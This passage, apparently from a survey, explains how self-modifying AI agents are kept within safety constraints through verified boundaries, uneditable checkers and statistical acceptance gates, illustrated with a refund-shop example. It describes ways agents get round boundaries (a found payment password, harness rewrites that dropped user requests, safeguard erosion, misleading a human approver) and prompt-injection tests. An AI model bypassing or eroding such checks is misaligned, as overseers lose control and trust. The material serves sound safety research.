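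A shop could test its refund rule similarly, by adding `instant_refund` to the agent and checking that the proof fails. The contract "no refund without an earlier approval" would pass that test. But it would also accept an agent with the `edit_amount` tool, which can raise a refund after it is approved, because the approval still came first. To catch that, the shop needs a contract that ties each payment to the approved amount, and verification won't reveal the need for it unless someone thinks to test a change in the amount.

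## The case for verifying a fixed boundary instead of each modification

If someone has to prove every modification safe, an agent that rewrites itself forty times a day needs forty proofs a day. Some of those proofs may be impossible, because nobody can calculate how a model will respond to a reworded prompt. *SEVerA* and Concordat avoid reasoning about the model, but they still check each new agent program. Other researchers put one verified layer between the agent and the outside world, prevent the agent from editing that layer, and let everything behind it change unchecked.

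In the shop, this layer could be a small payment gateway. Only the gateway has the password to the payment system, and it pays a refund only if its own records contain a human's approval for that refund and that amount. The agent can still give itself `instant_refund`, but if the tool requests $12 without an approval, the gateway rejects the request. A payment raised with `edit_amount` also fails, because it doesn't match the approved amount. `order_lookup` works as long as the gateway lets the agent read orders, and nobody has to inspect any of the three tools.

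Write B[A] for an agent A that acts only through a boundary B. The claim to prove for a constraint φ is

for every agent A: Traces(B[A]) ⊆ φ.

The predecessor and the candidate are both possible values of A, so one proof covers them and every later version. This shows that the constraint is preserved without comparing versions. However, φ can only be about things that the boundary can observe.

### Containment verification

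*Containment Verification*, by Royce Moon and Lav Varshney, proves a theorem of this form for agentic frameworks, the software that passes a model's decisions to tools. The shop's gateway can illustrate each step.

The first step is to assume nothing about the model. In the Dafny language, Moon and Varshney declare the call to the model as a method with no body. This gives the verifier only the type of the result, `Action`, so the proof has to cover every value of that type. Verification researchers call this "havoc". The gateway's action type might contain `request_approval`, `pay`, `read_order` and `message`, each with its arguments.

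The second step is to describe the boundary as two labelled transition systems, one abstract and one concrete. Each has a starting state and a set of steps. In each step, the model issues an action, the boundary emits an event to the outside world, and the state changes. The abstract system is the specification. For the gateway, its state could be the set of approved refunds that the shop has not yet paid, with their amounts. The concrete system models the code, and its state might be the rows of a database table. An action that the gateway refuses still counts as a step, but its event has no effect. An action can also have several possible next states, because a human may answer `request_approval` with a yes or a no.

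The safety policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is a condition on a single step, from state s to state s′ with event e. The gateway's policy is that if e pays refund r the amount x, then (r, x) is among the approved refunds in s. Write Π for the policy on the specification and Π* for the policy on the code. The code refines the specification if there is a relation between their states, and another between their events, that meet three conditions:

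- R1. The two starting states are related.
- R2. Suppose s and c are related states of the specification and the code. If the code can go from c to c′ on action a with event d, then the specification can go from s to some s′ on the same action with some event e, where e is related to d and s′ to c′.
- R3. For every such pair of steps, Π(s, a, e, s′) ⇒ Π*(c, a, d, c′).

R1 and R2 describe a simulation in which the boundary's code takes the place of the candidate and the specification takes the place of the predecessor. R3 ensures that the match doesn't lose anything the policy depends on. Suppose the specification's events recorded which refund the shop paid but left out the amount. The specification would then accept "paid refund 17" even if the code paid $150 on an approval of $15. R1 and R2 could still hold, but R3 would fail.

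The soundness theorem shows that if every step of the specification satisfies Π whatever actions arrive, and the code meets R1 to R3, then every step of the code satisfies Π* whatever the model does. The proof is a short induction.

1. Take any model and any run of the code with it. By R1, the code and the specification start in related states.
2. By R2, the specification can match the first step of the code using the same action, and the new states are related again. Repeating this builds a complete run of the specification with the same sequence of actions.
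3. By the first premise, every step of that run satisfies Π.
4. By R3, every step of the original run satisfies Π*.

The proof holds regardless of where the actions come from. Moon and Varshney treat the model as any function from the history so far to the next action, so a new prompt, fine-tuned weights or a different model is another such function. The theorem also holds if the agent rewrites itself halfway through a run, because the actions before and after the rewrite form one sequence and the theorem covers every sequence. A more capable successor has no advantage at this boundary, because the proof already covers the worst possible action at every step.

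### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a minimal framework in which a workflow is a graph and the model's action determines which edge to follow next. Its interface has four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take at most a fixed number of steps.

Language models wrote the specification, the concrete model and the proof. The pipeline ran four times on two workflows and used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens each time. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify each path through a workflow, and its compiler translated the verified code into Python. No formal proof connects the concrete model to the running Python, so Moon and Varshney also tested the program with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

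In one of the four runs, the proof succeeded without restricting which documents the agent could open, as it was meant to do. The workflow let the agent open documents from an approved list, but the pipeline's template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. The model writing the specification had access to the workflow's code in this run, detected the mismatch, and left the list of tool calls empty. "Every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no recorded tool calls. Dafny accepted the proof, which also passed the two tests that deliberately damage a proof to check whether verification fails. In the run where the model did not have access to the code, it recorded document reads as tool calls, so the theorem did restrict them.

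### What has to be trusted

The theorem removes the model, its prompts and its training from the list of things that people must trust. These items remain:

- the policy, which may not express what its author meant;
- the relations between the specification's states and events and those of the code;
- Dafny's verifier and compiler;
- the small piece of code that turns the model's output into a typed action;
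- the assumption that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the interface.

The last one, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, is the hardest to meet for an agent that writes code. If the refund agent can run Python and finds the payment system's password in an old configuration file, it can pay customers without contacting the gateway. The theorem about the gateway would still be true, but it would not prevent those payments. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a security monitor for agents, makes the same criticism of monitors that cover only an agent's declared tools, because whether they detect every effect depends on how they are deployed, not on the monitor itself.

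If the interface includes a general-purpose shell command, the guarantee is no stronger than whatever holds for the shell. Moon and Varshney recommend a narrow interface with a sandbox underneath. But people audit sandboxes rather than prove them correct, and in April 2026 researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade.

Two recent systems put the boundary where it can cover code the agent writes. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses a type checker. The agent acts by writing programs in Haskell, whose types record what effects a program can have. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography and may add only entries from the DBLP database. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of the type `Trusted Bib`, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can produce them. A program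 that tries to write an invented entry to the file fails the type check, so it never runs.

Zhou and colleagues also make no assumptions about the model's output, which in their case is a program. They prove that any property the type system guarantees for all well-typed programs still holds when those programs call agents. The proof replaces each call with ordinary code that obtains a program, checks its type and runs it only if the check succeeds, so the result is an ordinary well-typed program. An agent can call a sub-agent under stricter rules than its own but not under looser ones.

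In a worst-case test, sub-agents were made to follow every instruction that an attacker had planted in their data. Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, but all 735 attacks on each of four models failed once the policies were in place. The policies also blocked legitimate work, which reduced the number of tasks completed with Claude Opus 4.7 from 523 to 351 out of 735.

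*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary at the operating system instead. Tether runs each shell command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds its network traffic. It translates these records into a few abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload", and applies the command's effects only if the policy permits every action. A payment hidden in a Python script would appear as a network request like any other. The assumption that nothing bypasses the boundary then depends on the Linux kernel, the recording layer and the network proxy, all of which Sistla and colleagues list as trusted.

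### Capability tokens and release gates

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, by Deepak Soni, combines a boundary with a rule for changing it. In Soni's runtime, one component scores each proposed action for novelty and risk. Another, the control ring, uses that score and the action's category to return a verdict. If the verdict is "allow", the ring issues a capability token, a signed permission that works once and only for that action. Effectors, the components that act on the outside world, do nothing without a matching, unexpired token.

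Soni checked this design on a small model with verdicts, tokens, an effector and a supervisor who can stop an agent. The model has 291 reachable states, few enough for a program to visit them all. Soni also built faulty versions of the model and required the checker to find a violation in each, because a checker with a bug that hides every failure would otherwise give the same result as a working checker on a safe system. The checker searches breadth-first, so it finds the shortest path to a violation.

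| Property that held in all 291 states | Deliberate fault | Steps in the shortest violation |
|---|---|---|
| No action reaches an effector without a matching token from an "allow" verdict | An action can bypass the ring | 4 |
| Once the supervisor pauses or stops an agent, it does nothing in any later time step | An agent can escape the supervisor | 8 |
| A token works only once | An agent can reuse a token | 5 |

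The system can also propose changes to its own policy, under a tighten-only rule. It can adopt a change without human approval if the change makes the policy stricter and passes the tests, but a human has to approve any change that makes the policy looser. A fixed program determines whether a change makes the policy stricter or looser, regardless of how the system describes it. In Soni's demonstration, the system lowered the risk score at which it notifies someone from 0.80 to 0.59, and the change took effect automatically.

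This rule is an easy way to obtain refinement. If a policy judges each action separately, a stricter version permits only some of the action sequences that the old one permitted, so any safety property of the old sequences still holds. The rule doesn't protect usefulness, though, and a system that kept tightening its policy could end up blocking every refund.

In commercial agents, the most common arrangement lets permissions grow during use but not shrink, according to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which gives Claude Code's "always allow" option as one example. A person approves each expansion, as Soni's rule requires, but none of the production systems in the survey shows users how much they have permitted over a session.

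### What Soni proved and what Soni tested

The exhaustive check is a proof about 291 states of a simplified model. It doesn't cover the learned component that scores risk. If that component rates a harmful action as harmless, the ring issues a valid token and the effector carries out the action without violating any property in the table.

Soni reran the check at each of the six later releases. The original invariants held unchanged every time, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. Five of the six releases also added new invariants with their own small models or, in one case, property tests. The release that lets the system improve its own abilities has an acceptance gate with 72 possible inputs, and the checker covered all of them. Part of this stability is unsurprising, because if a release adds a memory system and leaves the model of the control ring alone, the same check has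 to give the same result. The releases therefore provide evidence about the running code only to the extent that the code still matches the model.

Soni tested that match by replaying execution traces through the model, which accepted a million legal traces and rejected one built to bypass the ring. The legal traces were synthetic, so the test couldn't show whether the real code ever produces an illegal one. The runtime also replays recorded traces whenever the code changes and monitors a sample of live events. In an attack test with a 7-billion-parameter model, none of 432 planted instructions caused a real action. In a separate test, the self-improvement loop raised a small model's accuracy from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected a candidate that had only become more confident. These results are encouraging, but they come from Soni's own tests of particular models, and Soni describes them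 as measured rather than proved.

### Keeping the checker outside what the agent may edit

All of these guarantees assume that the agent can't change the boundary. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that if a gate is inside the part an agent can edit, the agent could replace the gate and then make any change it liked. In Soni's runtime, the language for proposing changes can refer to thresholds and blocked categories but not to the ring or the tests, so no proposal can edit them.

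Recent self-modifying agents implement the same boundary in code. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent rewrite its prompts, tools and memory handling during a task, but a separate program called the guardian determines whether the rewritten version takes over. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) divides a research agent into an editable "genome" and a fixed kernel that contains the scoring programs, the hidden test data and the budget. The kernel rejects any edit to its own files, and a human must review any edit that raises the score by more than 0.3. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) lets an agent edit its whole harness, puts every safeguard outside the harness, and recommends the same for deployed systems.

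A checker that an agent can't edit may still check too little. Exo's guardian only tests whether the new version builds, unless someone writes a stricter one. In one of Ganesan's fully automatic runs, an agent wrote a score that pointed in the wrong direction, and none of the later checks caught it. Xu's system accepts any new version that runs and stays within the limits on its edits. Under that rule, the model GPT-5.6 Luna ended up with a rewritten harness that scored 9.23 points lower than the original 49-line program, partly because the new harness deleted users' requests from the conversation history. A payment gateway wouldn't catch that failure either, because an agent can lose a customer's request and still follow every payment rule.

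### When the boundary itself changes

Suppose the shop decides that loyalty members should get refunds under $20 without approval. Someone has to edit the gateway, and the theorem covered only the old version. The shop must now show that the new gateway still satisfies every other constraint, which is the refinement problem again. But a list of permissions is usually much smaller than a whole agent, so it is easier to analyse, and it changes less often. The code that enforces the permissions may still be large. Exo's core runtime, which includes its protected parts, has about 20,000 lines, while the initial version of the part that the agent edits has about 1,000.

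Even in a short list of permissions, widening one can block a legitimate task as well as allow a forbidden one. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example with two single-use permissions. The first allows an agent to delete file B, and the second allows it to delete file A. For each request, a monitor searches the list in order and uses up the first permission that fits. The agent can therefore delete A and then B. If the first permission is widened to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, and the later request to delete B fails. The agent can also now delete A twice, which the old list prevented.

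The same example in reverse is a problem for the tighten-only rule. Narrowing the first permission back to B looks like a tightening, but it allows "delete A, then delete B", which the wider list refused. For permissions that agents can use up, a program therefore has to compare the sequences of actions that two policies allow, not just the wording of their rules. Soni's thresholds and blocked categories avoid this problem because applying them doesn't use them up.

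Two separate comparisons matter here.

Legitimate tasks still work: Allowed(old) ⊆ Allowed(new).
Nothing new becomes possible: Allowed(new) ⊆ Allowed(old).

Shivakumar and colleagues certify the first with a simulation. A program proposes a relation between the usage counters of the old and new permissions. The proof checker Lean then confirms that whenever the old list permits a call, the new list permits it too and the counters remain related. On 51 revisions that the team wrote, the method certified all 21 that preserved legitimate tasks and none of the 30 that broke one. In an application that emails a report, they raised the limit from one message to two. The revision passed because every old task still worked, yet the agent could now send a second message. A shop that cares about safety needs the second comparison as well, or a fresh proof of the constraint. (A solver can sometimes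 compare two policy files directly.)

A policy language can also make some edits safe by construction. In Tether, a policy may "require" another, and Sistla and colleagues prove in Lean that nothing in the outer policy can permit an action that the required one denies. If the gateway's policy required "no payment without approval", later authors could add any exception without creating a way around that rule. The loyalty discount would need a change to the required policy itself, so reviewers would know to check for changes there.

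### Constraints on content

A boundary can detect that the refund agent has sent a message to a customer, but not whether the message is true. If a candidate starts falsely telling customers that the shop never refunds sale items, every message is still a permitted action. Moon and Varshney exclude honesty, deception and manipulation from their theorem for this reason.

Dishonest content can also undermine constraints that the boundary does enforce. The gateway pays once a human has approved, and the human relies on the agent's description of the case. If the agent reports a broken kettle that the customer never mentioned, an approval based on that report is still genuine, and the payment complies with the policy. The monitor that Shivakumar and colleagues built has the same limit. It checks that an approval exists and has not been used before, but it does not check the reviewer's judgement.

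Sistla and colleagues evaluated Tether on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Among the runs whose actions Tether can model, it blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 4.7% of harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, a monitor based on a language model, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7% of harmless runs. But judging 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other requires understanding the content, for example to notice that an agent has put malicious code in a file it was allowed to edit, and no formal monitor can do this. A language model could classify the content and pass its verdict to the boundary, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

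### Harmless actions that add up

Most rule-based defences for agents inspect one pending call at a time, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Sistla and colleagues use three commands to show why this is not enough. In their example, `servers.csv` is sensitive and `report.txt` is a public status report.

| Command | Label on `report.txt` afterwards | Tether's decision |
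|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | public | allow |
| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | sensitive | allow |
| Upload `report.txt` | sensitive | deny |

The first and third commands are identical, so a rule that checks only the command has to treat them alike. Tether treats them differently because it keeps a label for each file and passes the label on whenever data moves. Even if the agent copied the data through ten temporary files, the last upload would still fail.

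Labels of this kind have to be conservative. When an agent searches the whole disk for a word, the search opens every file, including secret ones, and Tether treats the agent as having read them all. Such cases caused 17 of its 74 false alarms.

The policy Π in the containment theorem can also refer to the state before and after each step. PocketFlow's limit on the number of steps is a simple case. The shop could have its gateway add up each customer's refunds and refuse any payment that takes the total above what the customer spent. But someone has to think of tracking that total beforehand. A gateway that records only approvals would still pay ten approved refunds for the same $15 kettle, even though its proof was correct.

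The boundary's records also have to survive the agent's modifications. If the refund agent kept the list of completed payments in its own memory, a candidate that reorganised that memory could lose the list and pay twice on one approval. Krentsel and colleagues therefore keep an agent's history outside the part it can edit, and new versions can add to it but not delete from it. Tether's labels can also carry over to new versions. If an agent reads the sensitive file and then writes a note for its successor, the note gets the sensitive label, and a successor that reads the note faces the same upload restrictions.

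## The case for accepting modifications on statistical evidence

Whether the refund agent tells customers the truth depends on how a language model responds to thousands of different people, so neither a payment gateway nor a proof about the agent's code can establish it. The shop can still learn a good deal by running the candidate on a sample of conversations and counting how often it says something false.

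Supporters argue that statistical evidence is the strongest available for behaviour that comes from a learned model. Proofs such as *SEVerA*'s cover only the code around the model, whereas a trial runs the model, prompts, memory and tools together, without anyone having to describe how they work inside. The shop has to accept that the conclusion may be wrong and applies only to the kind of input it sampled. Supporters want the shop to set the probability of error in advance.

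### Why a better score is not enough

Most self-improving agents keep a change if it scores higher on a small set of test tasks. If the shop has 40 test conversations, a candidate that is exactly as good as its predecessor will still score higher fairly often, by luck. An agent that proposes hundreds of changes will therefore adopt many useless ones and some harmful ones.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the usual rule for accepting changes on small language models that revised their own prompts. One proposed edit was a real improvement, and the others were mostly noise. The rule accepted the real improvement, but 30% to 42% of the changes it accepted brought no gain on a separate set of problems. When no real improvement was available, it still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run.

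The winning score also overstates how good the new agent is. Hu and Tang (2026) found in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the final score exceeded accuracy on unseen tasks by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. However, stricter acceptance rules didn't produce better agents than the usual rule over whole runs, so reliability is a stronger reason to use them than performance.

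### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues keep the original Gödel machine's requirement that a modification justify itself before adoption, but replace the proof with a statistical test. In their Statistical Gödel Machine, the agent can search for improvements however it likes, using development data. It then has to choose one candidate and freeze it. The gate draws fresh inputs z₁, z₂, … and runs both versions on each of them. If r is a score between 0 and 1, each pair of runs gives a difference

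Xᵢ = r(candidate, zᵢ) − r(predecessor, zᵢ).

Pairing removes much of the noise because an unusually easy customer raises both scores. Let μ be the average difference over all inputs the shop might draw. The gate keeps the null hypothesis that the candidate is no improvement (μ ≤ 0) until the evidence goes against it.

The gate measures the evidence with an imaginary bet. It starts with 1 unit of money, and after each pair it multiplies the money by 1 + λXᵢ, where λ is a fraction fixed beforehand:

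Eₙ = (1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂) … (1 + λXₙ).

Say the score is 1 for a resolved complaint and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. If only the candidate resolves the complaint, the money grows by half. If only the predecessor does, the money halves, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The gate accepts when the money reaches 1/α, to keep the chance of a false acceptance at α. For α = 0.05 the target is 20, which takes eight wins with no losses.

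The shop can check the running total after every pair and stop as soon as it reaches 20. If the candidate is no improvement, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so no stopping rule can raise the expected money above the initial 1 unit. If the shop stops on reaching 20, and this happens with probability q, the expected money is at least 20q, so q is at most 1 in 20. This result is Ville's inequality. An ordinary test at the 5% level works only for a sample size chosen in advance. Someone who checks it after every pair and stops at the first favourable result will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

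The choice of λ affects how easily the gate detects real improvements. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues where every difference was +1 or −1, betting with λ = 0.2 made money in the long run only if the true average gain exceeded about 0.1. They therefore describe a version that divides the money among several values of λ. The gate has to use values and shares fixed before the trials, because picking the most successful λ afterwards would invalidate the test.

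### An error budget for the whole sequence

A 5% risk may be acceptable for one modification. But if an agent proposes 40 useless modifications, and each independently has a 5% chance of acceptance, the probability of accepting at least one is 87%. The Statistical Gödel Machine therefore sets a budget δ for the whole sequence and gives the k-th attempt

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

The theorem bounds the probability of ever accepting a candidate that is not an improvement by δ, however many attempts there are. With δ = 0.05, the allowed error probability is 0.025 for the first attempt, about 0.0083 for the second and about 0.00045 for the tenth.

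1. Consider attempt k, given everything that happened before it. If the candidate is no improvement, the betting test accepts it with probability at most α_k. Averaging over all possible histories, the probability that candidate k is no improvement and the gate accepts it is also at most α_k.
2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound.
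3. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the sum of the α_k is δ(1 − 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 + …), which never exceeds δ.

The union bound doesn't require the attempts to be independent, which matters because each accepted change affects what the agent proposes next. Every attempt, including a failed one, uses up its share of the budget, and a restart must not set k back to 1. Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, the test data and the budget records where the agent can't edit them.

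A schedule like this is easy to get wrong. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, an agent architecture with a similar gate but shares that shrink more slowly. One natural formula for such shares, δ/[2k log²(k + 1)], adds up to about 1.69δ, so a budget of 5% would allow about 8.5%. SEA divides by 3.39 instead of 2, which brings the total to δ.

### What the full gate added in experiments

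Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a program that estimates areas under curves. Each modification changed how finely the program divided a curve. The team had computed every result beforehand, so they knew which modifications were real improvements. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each.

| Acceptance rule | Runs with at least one false acceptance | Tasks solved at the end | Paired trials per run |
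|---|---|---|---|
| Screening on 8 pairs only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a betting test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then the full gate with an error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The full gate eliminated the false acceptances but used about 8.9 times the resources of screening alone. Testing each candidate separately at the 5% level did equally well with slightly fewer resources than the gate. With a stricter definition of a solved task, screening alone made no errors, so the gate used more resources without reducing errors.

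The budget made more difference in a second simulation with noisier scores, where it reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. But almost all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, and it also rejected more real improvements. In the settings with small gains, it accepted about 0.3 useful changes per run, compared with 1.3 for separate tests.

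A risk budget for the whole run may not be worthwhile when the goal is better performance. ZayxShawn leaves it out of PACE, which limits the risk only for each candidate, after finding that a correction across candidates sometimes made the gate miss the one real improvement. The case for a budget is stronger with safety constraints. Accepting a useless change usually leaves the agent no worse than before, but an accepted candidate that breaks a rule more often will keep doing so until someone notices.

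### How many trials an improvement takes

For a test with a fixed number of paired trials, Wu and colleagues show that the gate will accept a candidate with true gain μ with probability at least 1 − β if

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))².

Suppose a candidate resolves two more complaints in every hundred, so μ = 0.02, and the shop wants a 90% chance of recognising this on the tenth attempt. With δ = 0.05, α₁₀ is 1/2,200, and

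n > 5,000 × (√ln 2,200 + √ln 10)² ≈ 5,000 × (2.77 + 1.52)² ≈ 92,000.

This requires 184,000 conversations, since each trial runs both agents. At ten cents a conversation, one decision would cost over $18,000. The formula assumes only that the differences are between −1 and 1, so a sharper test may need fewer trials if the two agents usually get the same result. Detecting a gain five times as large takes only a twenty-fifth as many trials.

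Wu and colleagues applied the method to an image classifier, using 25,000 paired trials per decision. The gate accepted a modification that raised accuracy by almost 12 points. It rejected the next candidate, which was 0.43 points better on the development data but 0.02 points worse on the confirmation images. Each confirmation took about half a minute of computing, and an agent would need far more than that to run tens of thousands of conversations.

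### Protecting what already works

An average can rise while some customers get worse service. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, therefore consider failed and successful tasks separately. Let Z be the share of tasks the current agent fails, L the amount that changes on failed tasks add to the overall score, and D the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks it already handles well. Then

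overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)D.

If the refund agent fails 20% of conversations and the shop allows D to be 0.05, L must exceed 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the score on failed conversations must rise by more than 0.2 on average. The two-gate rule accepts a candidate only if the estimate of L is high enough, the estimate of D is low enough, and the guaranteed gain is still positive after allowing for sampling error in all three quantities.

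The allowance for sampling error makes the rule very strict when data are scarce. Cai and colleagues applied a rule of this type to 288 modifications of an agent that solves data-science problems, with 48 validation tasks in each of four settings, and two modifications passed. In a separate audit with repeated runs, between 26% and 39% of the modifications appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agent had generated them. One modification was rejected because its lower confidence limit for L was 0.038, below the required 0.05, although the estimate itself was 0.146. Further runs supported the improvement, so the rule had rejected a useful change for lack of data.

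*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses much less evidence per decision. Its agent writes new rules for itself after failures. Where possible, a gate outside the agent then replays up to three failed sessions and up to two protected ones (sessions where some part of the agent's work had gone well). A rule stays if it improves the score for the failure by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and no measured score drops by that much. The agents proposed 2,306 rules in 16 runs, and the gate retired 1,062 of them. It retired 383 of those based on replay results, including 211 that had fixed the original problem but damaged a protected session.

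A gate that checked only the original problem would have kept all 211 rules. But the actual gate has no stated error rate, and it probably missed other damage because each check used only two protected sessions. When replay was impossible, it checked only whether the failure recurred in the next three sessions and didn't test protected behaviour. In the four runs that relied entirely on this weaker check, it retired no rules.

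### Reward, violation rate and "never"

None of these results shows that the agent keeps its constraints. Suppose that in every 100,000 conversations the predecessor resolves 80,000 complaints and gives out another customer's address ten times. One candidate resolves 83,000 and gives out an address 40 times. If the score counts only resolved complaints, a large enough trial will confirm that this candidate has a higher average reward, even though its violation rate is four times the predecessor's. A second candidate also resolves 83,000 but gives out an address only ten times. Its violation rate is the same as the predecessor's, but it still violates the constraint "never give out another customer's address".

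Stronger evidence of higher reward can make an agent less safe. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) gave agents four written safeguards and repeatedly proposed deleting one of them. In a simulated operations service, one safeguard told the agent to ask an item's owner before deleting it. Asking took a step, and sometimes the owner never replied, so removing the safeguard increased the number of completed tasks. When the safeguard lowered task success by 15 points, a significance test on batches of 20 tasks kept the agent protected in all six runs. With batches of 40, the agent lost its protection in all six, because the test could now detect that deleting the safeguard improved the score.

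Trials can support a claim about the violation rate, but not the claim that a violation will never happen. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. After n clean trials, the shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. A thousand clean conversations show that it is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean conversations, and a single violation among them would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 100,000. The limit never reaches zero.

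The safety checks in self-improvement loops are usually far smaller. In the experiments by So and colleagues, a typical batch contained four tasks that could reveal harm. If a harm occurs in 5% of trials, four trials have only a 19% chance of detecting it.

### A certificate for violation rates

The betting certificate can be about violations instead of reward. Let V be 1 if an agent breaks the constraint on an input and 0 if it doesn't, and let

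Yᵢ = V(candidate, zᵢ) − V(predecessor, zᵢ).

The shop chooses a margin m, the smallest rise in the violation rate that it wants to rule out. The null hypothesis is now that the candidate's rate is higher by at least m, so the average of Y is at least m. After each pair, the gate multiplies its money by

1 + λ(m − Yᵢ).

Under the null hypothesis, m − Yᵢ is zero or negative on average, so the bet is again fair or unfavourable, and the gate can accept when the money reaches 1/α_k. The union-bound proof still applies, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the gate never accepts a candidate whose violation rate exceeds its predecessor's by m or more.

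The margin can't be zero, because no finite number of trials can distinguish an equal rate from one that is very slightly higher. A small margin requires many pairs. With m = 1 in 100,000, α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, the gate needs about 600,000 pairs without any violation. Setting λ close to 1 halves this number, but then one new violation removes almost all the money. With λ = 0.5, a new violation halves the money, and the gate needs about 139,000 more clean pairs to recover.

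Comparing an agent with its predecessor isn't much use if the predecessor often broke the rule, as Sikaroudi's airline-booking agent did. The shop can instead set an absolute limit by treating the predecessor as an agent that never breaks the rule, so that V(predecessor, zᵢ) is always zero. The next table shows how the error budget affects the number of trials. The third column assumes a 90% chance of detecting the gain, and the last uses a test with a fixed sample size and no violations.

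| Attempt | α_k for δ = 0.05 | Paired trials to detect a gain of 0.02 | Clean trials to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 59,000 | 369,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 92,000 | 770,000 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 126,000 | 1,222,000 |

The allowed error falls by a factor of about 5,000 between the first attempt and the hundredth, but the number of clean trials required only slightly more than triples. That number is large mainly because the harm is rare.

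*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) combines the two kinds of test. A candidate has to show a worthwhile gain on at least one main objective and must not fall more than a set margin below a fixed reference version on any protected measure. Using a fixed reference prevents small permitted losses from building up unnoticed. The candidate also has to pass mandatory checks, such as those on tool permissions, and no test score can compensate for failing one. The shop could make "no address given out" a protected measure and leave "no payment without approval" to the gateway.

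Each conversation still has to be checked for violations. A program can detect an unapproved payment, but detecting a false statement about sale items may need a language model as judge, and a candidate might write in a style that the judge favours. To correct for this, Lonkar compares the judge with a more trusted procedure, such as human review, on a separate sample for every candidate, and subtracts an upper limit on the judge's bias. In a simulation where the judge overrated candidates by 0.25, a gate without this correction accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, while the corrected gate accepted none. For the shop, the correction would mean more human review for every proposed modification.

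### Inputs the trials did not represent

Every certificate of this kind describes the average violation rate over the inputs from which the shop drew its trials. Suppose an odd sequence of words makes the refund agent reveal another customer's address, and ordinary customers type it once in ten million conversations. A test of 300,000 conversations will miss it 97% of the time, and the very low violation rate on the certificate will still be correct. But a fraudster who discovers the words will use them in every conversation, and the violation rate in those conversations will be 100%. The shop can add known attacks to its trials, but attackers can look for ones it hasn't tested.

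The certificate can also fail without an attacker. If P is the distribution of inputs in the trials and Q the distribution after deployment, then

violation rate under Q ≤ violation rate under P + d(P, Q),

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. If 1% of conversations are now about a product that didn't exist during the trials, d is about 0.01. The guaranteed limit rises from 0.001% to about 1%, a thousand times as high. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials no longer show that. Cai and colleagues subtract a distance of this kind from their guaranteed gains when the tasks change, which helps only if someone can put a limit on the change.

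Reusing old recorded inputs doesn't solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues allow a gate to draw repeatedly from a fixed collection of inputs, as long as it makes new random draws for each candidate. The resulting certificate covers only that collection, and running more trials doesn't extend it to other inputs.

A modification can change who contacts the agent. If a candidate is more generous with small refunds, word may spread and attract people with false claims. Sengupta's gate subtracts a penalty from the measured gain. The penalty depends on how far the candidate's scores differ from the predecessor's and on an estimate of how strongly the agent's changes affect its inputs. The penalty is too small if that estimate is too low, and Sengupta leaves open whether the overall error guarantee still holds when an agent influences its own inputs. The live software-engineering tests of SEA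 omitted this gate because it took too long to run.

Finally, the certificate applies only to the exact agent that the gate tested, including its model. One modified harness tested by So and colleagues misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with the model used during self-improvement, but in 57.5% with a weaker model. The weaker model had relied on safeguards that the stronger one did not need. A shop that switches its agent to a cheaper model therefore needs new trials, even if the prompts stay the same.

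## The case that no general guarantee is possible

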